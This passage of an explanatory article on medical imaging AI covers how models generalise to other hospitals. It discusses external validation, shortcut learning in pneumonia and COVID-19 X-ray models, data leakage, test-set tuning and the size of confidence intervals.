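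Extrapolating a learning curve works best over a short distance. Cho and colleagues were less than one point off when they extrapolated from 200 to 1,000 slices per region, on an easy task with ten runs at each size. Lee and colleagues trained a forecasting network on their own curves, and it was most reliable once it had results from at least half of the data. A hospital with 2,000 labelled X-rays can therefore make a reasonable estimate for 4,000 if the new images and labels come from the same source, the network and its starting weights stay the same, and the target performance is well below the ceiling. It would do better to collect 50,000 in stages and measure again after each one.

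The measured part of the curve is useful even without a forecast. If the hospital plots training and test performance together and repeats each run several times, it can see whether the gap between them is shrinking, whether some runs have failed and whether the last few hundred images made any difference. These measurements apply only to new images from the same source as the test set.

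## Tests on images from other hospitals

The bounds, formulas and learning curves described so far assume that new images come from the same source as the training images. Medical models often fail because this assumption is false. Hospitals have different scanners and patients, store their images differently, and apply different thresholds for calling a finding pneumonia. A model can therefore generalise well to new patients at one hospital and badly to patients at another.

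Internal validation tests a model on held-back cases from the same source as its training data. External validation tests it on data from hospitals, scanners or patients not used to develop it. Most researchers do only internal validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found external validation in 18.8% of studies.

### How much performance drops

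The typical drop in performance is modest, but some drops are very large. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) reviews several hundred studies, 77 of which allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%). *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) cites another review, in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% dropped by more than 10%.

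These averages may be too favourable, because teams with strong models are more likely to seek an external test. Good internal results also don't guarantee good external ones. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) found that, in studies predicting how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment, internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs tended to fall.

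Even a precise average AUC is a poor guide to performance at a new hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled 14 studies with 1,214,885 examinations and got an average AUC of 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). The prediction interval, the range where the AUC in a new screening programme would probably fall, was 0.731 to 0.960. An AUC at the lower end is clearly worse than an average radiologist's. More examinations from the same programmes would do little to narrow this range, because it reflects differences between programmes.

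### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied why performance drops on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs, trained it on one or both of the larger collections, and tested it on new patients from each source.

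| Training images | AUC, same source | AUC, other large hospital | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 on the combined test is misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the same model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, not much better than the single-hospital models. The combined test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the image, had an AUC of 0.861.

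A network can easily apply such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

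The drop could still have come from another difference between the hospitals, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
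|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the model did on internal test images, but all four unbalanced models did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on the internal ones. A rule based on patients per parameter would have predicted the same performance for all five models. The balanced model had the lowest internal AUC and the highest external AUC, so a team choosing between the five by internal validation would have rejected it. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contains only 39 pneumonia cases, and chance could explain some of the differences within the last column.

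The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could classify portable X-rays as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

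### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Shortcut learning is when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, of the University of Washington, looked for shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built a model representative of dozens of published ones, made small changes to produce hundreds of versions, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new datasets.

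To find out why, they first mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. They then used a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, which usually fooled the original models. Finally, they swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predictions changed. This last test is the most convincing because the lungs stayed the same. Performance changed a lot with the data but little with the architecture. The university's Allen School (2021) summarises the finding as models relying on shortcuts instead of genuine signs of disease.

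COVID-19 datasets were especially prone to shortcuts because researchers often took the positive and negative images from different places. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 studies in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* and found that 16 used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group. A model trained on these and on adults with COVID-19 could score well by telling children from adults. They also cite Maguolo and colleagues, who removed the lungs from the images and found that a model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.9997.

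*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a direct way to test a dataset for shortcuts, using detectors that each respond to one non-medical feature, such as sharpness. If such a detector separates the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. Detectors for sharpness and contrast succeeded on COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, since each detector finds only the feature it was built for.

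Roberts and colleagues started with 2,212 papers published or posted between January and October 2020. They excluded most of the relevant ones because the methods were too poorly documented to reproduce, and judged that none of the remaining 61 described a model of potential clinical use. Forty-seven had only internal validation. Of the 13 that reported external validation, one used a test dataset that included the model's training images.

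They also had to judge whether each study had enough patients. The standard checklist's threshold was 20 events per variable, but they doubted that this could show whether a deep network would overfit. As a rough rule, they rated the risk of bias as high for fewer than 500 COVID-19 images and low for more than 2,000. Even the seven studies with balanced training sets of more than 2,000 images did not produce a model that met the standard for clinical use either.

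### Four failures that people call overfitting

Gadepally and Lakhani (2022), in *Overfitting and Generalization of AI in Medical Imaging*, use "overfitting" both for learning the noise in a training set and for training on unrepresentative patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that all six models it examined did worse on outside data, and suggests that models "overfit to site-specific features". Roberts and colleagues describe "community-wide overfitting" when many teams compete on one public dataset. People also often blame overfitting when scores later drop because images from the same patient were in both the training and test sets. These failures have different causes and remedies.

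| Failure | Does a test on held-back images from the same source reveal it? | Would more images from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising noise | Yes | Usually |
| Learning a hospital's marks | No | No |
| The same patient in training and test sets | No | No, if researchers still split by image |
| Repeated tuning on one test set | No | Only if they go into the test set |

A network that memorises noise learns chance patterns in its sample of patients. These patterns do not recur in the next sample, so training on a larger sample usually makes them less influential. The exceptions described earlier include a network trained to a perfect fit when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, and a network close to its interpolation threshold.

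If a metal token goes with pneumonia at one hospital, the association recurs in every new batch of images from that hospital. Unlike a chance pattern, it is only reinforced by ten times as many images. On Chatterjee and Zielinski's account, gradient descent makes this worse because it favours features that many examples share, and thousands of images from a hospital share marks like this token.

A model can learn a shortcut from very few images. Gadepally and Lakhani describe an unpublished experiment with a tuberculosis model that was more than 90% accurate. After it was retrained on fewer than ten normal X-rays with a particular label in the corner, it called other normal X-rays with that label tuberculosis. Images that break the link between the label and the diagnosis help, such as X-rays of healthy patients with the label and sick patients without it.

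**Leakage.** When images of one patient are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the patient. Suppose each patient has four X-rays, about the average in the 2022 radiology review, and a hospital puts a random 80% of the images in the training set. The chance that a test image's patient has all three other X-rays in the test set too is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So 99.2% of test images have another X-ray of the same patient in the training set, whether the hospital has 100 patients or 100,000. Leakage doesn't necessarily make a model worse, but it hides how poorly the model performs on new patients.

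Merged public datasets can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. Roberts and colleagues call them "Frankenstein" datasets, and describe one whose makers didn't realise that one of the collections they had combined already contained another.

Repeated tuning on the same test images can inflate a model's score. Suppose a team tries 20 designs, each of which would be right for 90% of new patients, and scores them all on the same 200 images. Chance moves each score by about two points, so if the designs' errors are independent, the best score will be about 94% on average. The extra four points would disappear on fresh images. With 5,000 test images, the inflation would be only 0.8 points, but more training images would not remove it. The inflation is smaller if the designs make similar mistakes.

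When many teams use the same public dataset, this problem can arise even if each team is careful. Roberts and colleagues warn about this but didn't measure how much it inflated the published scores. They also found that most of the papers calculated sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) from the test data without explaining how the threshold was chosen. Choosing the threshold that looks best on the test set is a form of tuning on that set.

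### Many images from one hospital, or fewer from several

Zech and colleagues tested models trained on different datasets on X-rays from Indiana. The model trained on the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, had an AUC of 0.725. The model trained on the balanced cohort, which had a third fewer patients and came from two hospitals, had an AUC of 0.732, and the model trained on Mount Sinai's 42,396 X-rays had an AUC of 0.756. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Having the most images brought no visible advantage, but the results do not prove that training on a large single-site dataset gives worse results at other hospitals than training on a smaller, varied one.

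Training on images from several hospitals can also hurt performance if the disease is much more common at one of them. The model trained on the cohort with nearly all its pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.641 in Indiana, although that cohort was as varied as the balanced one. Training on both full collections gave the best AUC there, 0.815, despite a very uneven split, but that training set was larger as well as more varied, and it had far more pneumonia cases than the NIH data or the cohorts.

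A much bigger test suggests that training on varied scans works well for outlining brain tumours. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, so that each could run them on its own MRI scans without sharing the images. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed nothing to training. The models had been trained on a large collection of scans from many centres, and most had not been designed to cope with new hospitals. At most sites, the median overlap between the best model's outlines and the experts' was above 0.9, compared with a typical overlap of about 0.83 between two experts.

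The models still did clearly worse at several institutions, and they badly mislabelled individual scans even at hospitals that had supplied training data. For example, the best model labelled bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour. Scores varied much more between hospitals than between the top models at any one hospital. Zenk and colleagues attribute the good typical results to the large, diverse training set. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same models on a single hospital's scans for comparison.

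Richer labels can help too. Vakanski and Xian tested their breast ultrasound networks on three other collections. Accuracy fell significantly, but the networks also trained to outline tumours did better on all three than those trained only to classify them.

### Checks that reveal the failures

The simplest precaution is to split the data by patient before doing anything else. Zech and colleagues did this for the two large collections. The Indiana images had no patient identifiers, so for the pneumonia models Zech and colleagues kept that whole collection for testing. Teams that merge public datasets also need to look for duplicates.

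A test set shows the effects of tuning only if nobody has tuned on it. The team should use a separate validation set to choose the architecture, the threshold for calling an X-ray positive, and when to stop training, and then use the test set once. If the team changes the model because the result is disappointing, the next unbiased test will need X-rays from new patients.

External validation is the only one of these checks that can reveal a model's reliance on a hospital's marks, and one outside hospital may not be enough. The NIH-trained model did significantly worse at Mount Sinai than on NIH images, but not in Indiana, so a test in Indiana alone would have missed this drop. Performance can also fall over time within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays from one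 institution and got an AUC of 0.76. It fell to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution, whose data collection ended eleven months later.

A model can score lower on another hospital's images because the labels there follow a different standard or contain errors. Mount Sinai's labels included pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Zenk and colleagues inspected 1,201 of their test cases and found major errors in the experts' outlines for 125 (10.4%). Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly, but it could in a smaller test. External validation therefore works best when someone also looks at the images the model got wrong.

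The test set must also be large enough for the claim. If a model is right for a share p of n independent test cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 90% accuracy on 200 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 0.021. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

| Test cases | Correct | Approximate 95% interval for the true accuracy |
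|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 82% to 98% |
| 200 | 180 | 86% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 89% to 91% |

If a model is 90% accurate on 50 test cases, the margin of error is about eight points by the usual approximation. An exact calculation gives a slightly wider interval, from 78% to 97%. A study of that size cannot show that a model with 90% accuracy is better than one with 85%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Yet only 6 of the 32 COVID-19 diagnosis studies with clear image counts tested on more than 1,000 images, and 23 of the 37 deep learning papers gave no confidence intervals.

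The number of cases that matters depends on the claim, and for sensitivity it is the number of patients who have the disease. Indiana had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 pneumonia cases. The joint model caught 38 of them, a sensitivity of 97%, with an interval of 87% to nearly 100%.

This margin covers only chance variation in sampling patients from the same source. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* (2021) describes a network that detects abnormalities in pictures from a swallowed camera capsule. It was 97.9% accurate on 80,000 internal test images, for which the formula gives a margin of about 0.1 percentage points. On 256,591 external images, its accuracy was 85.5%, and its specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%.
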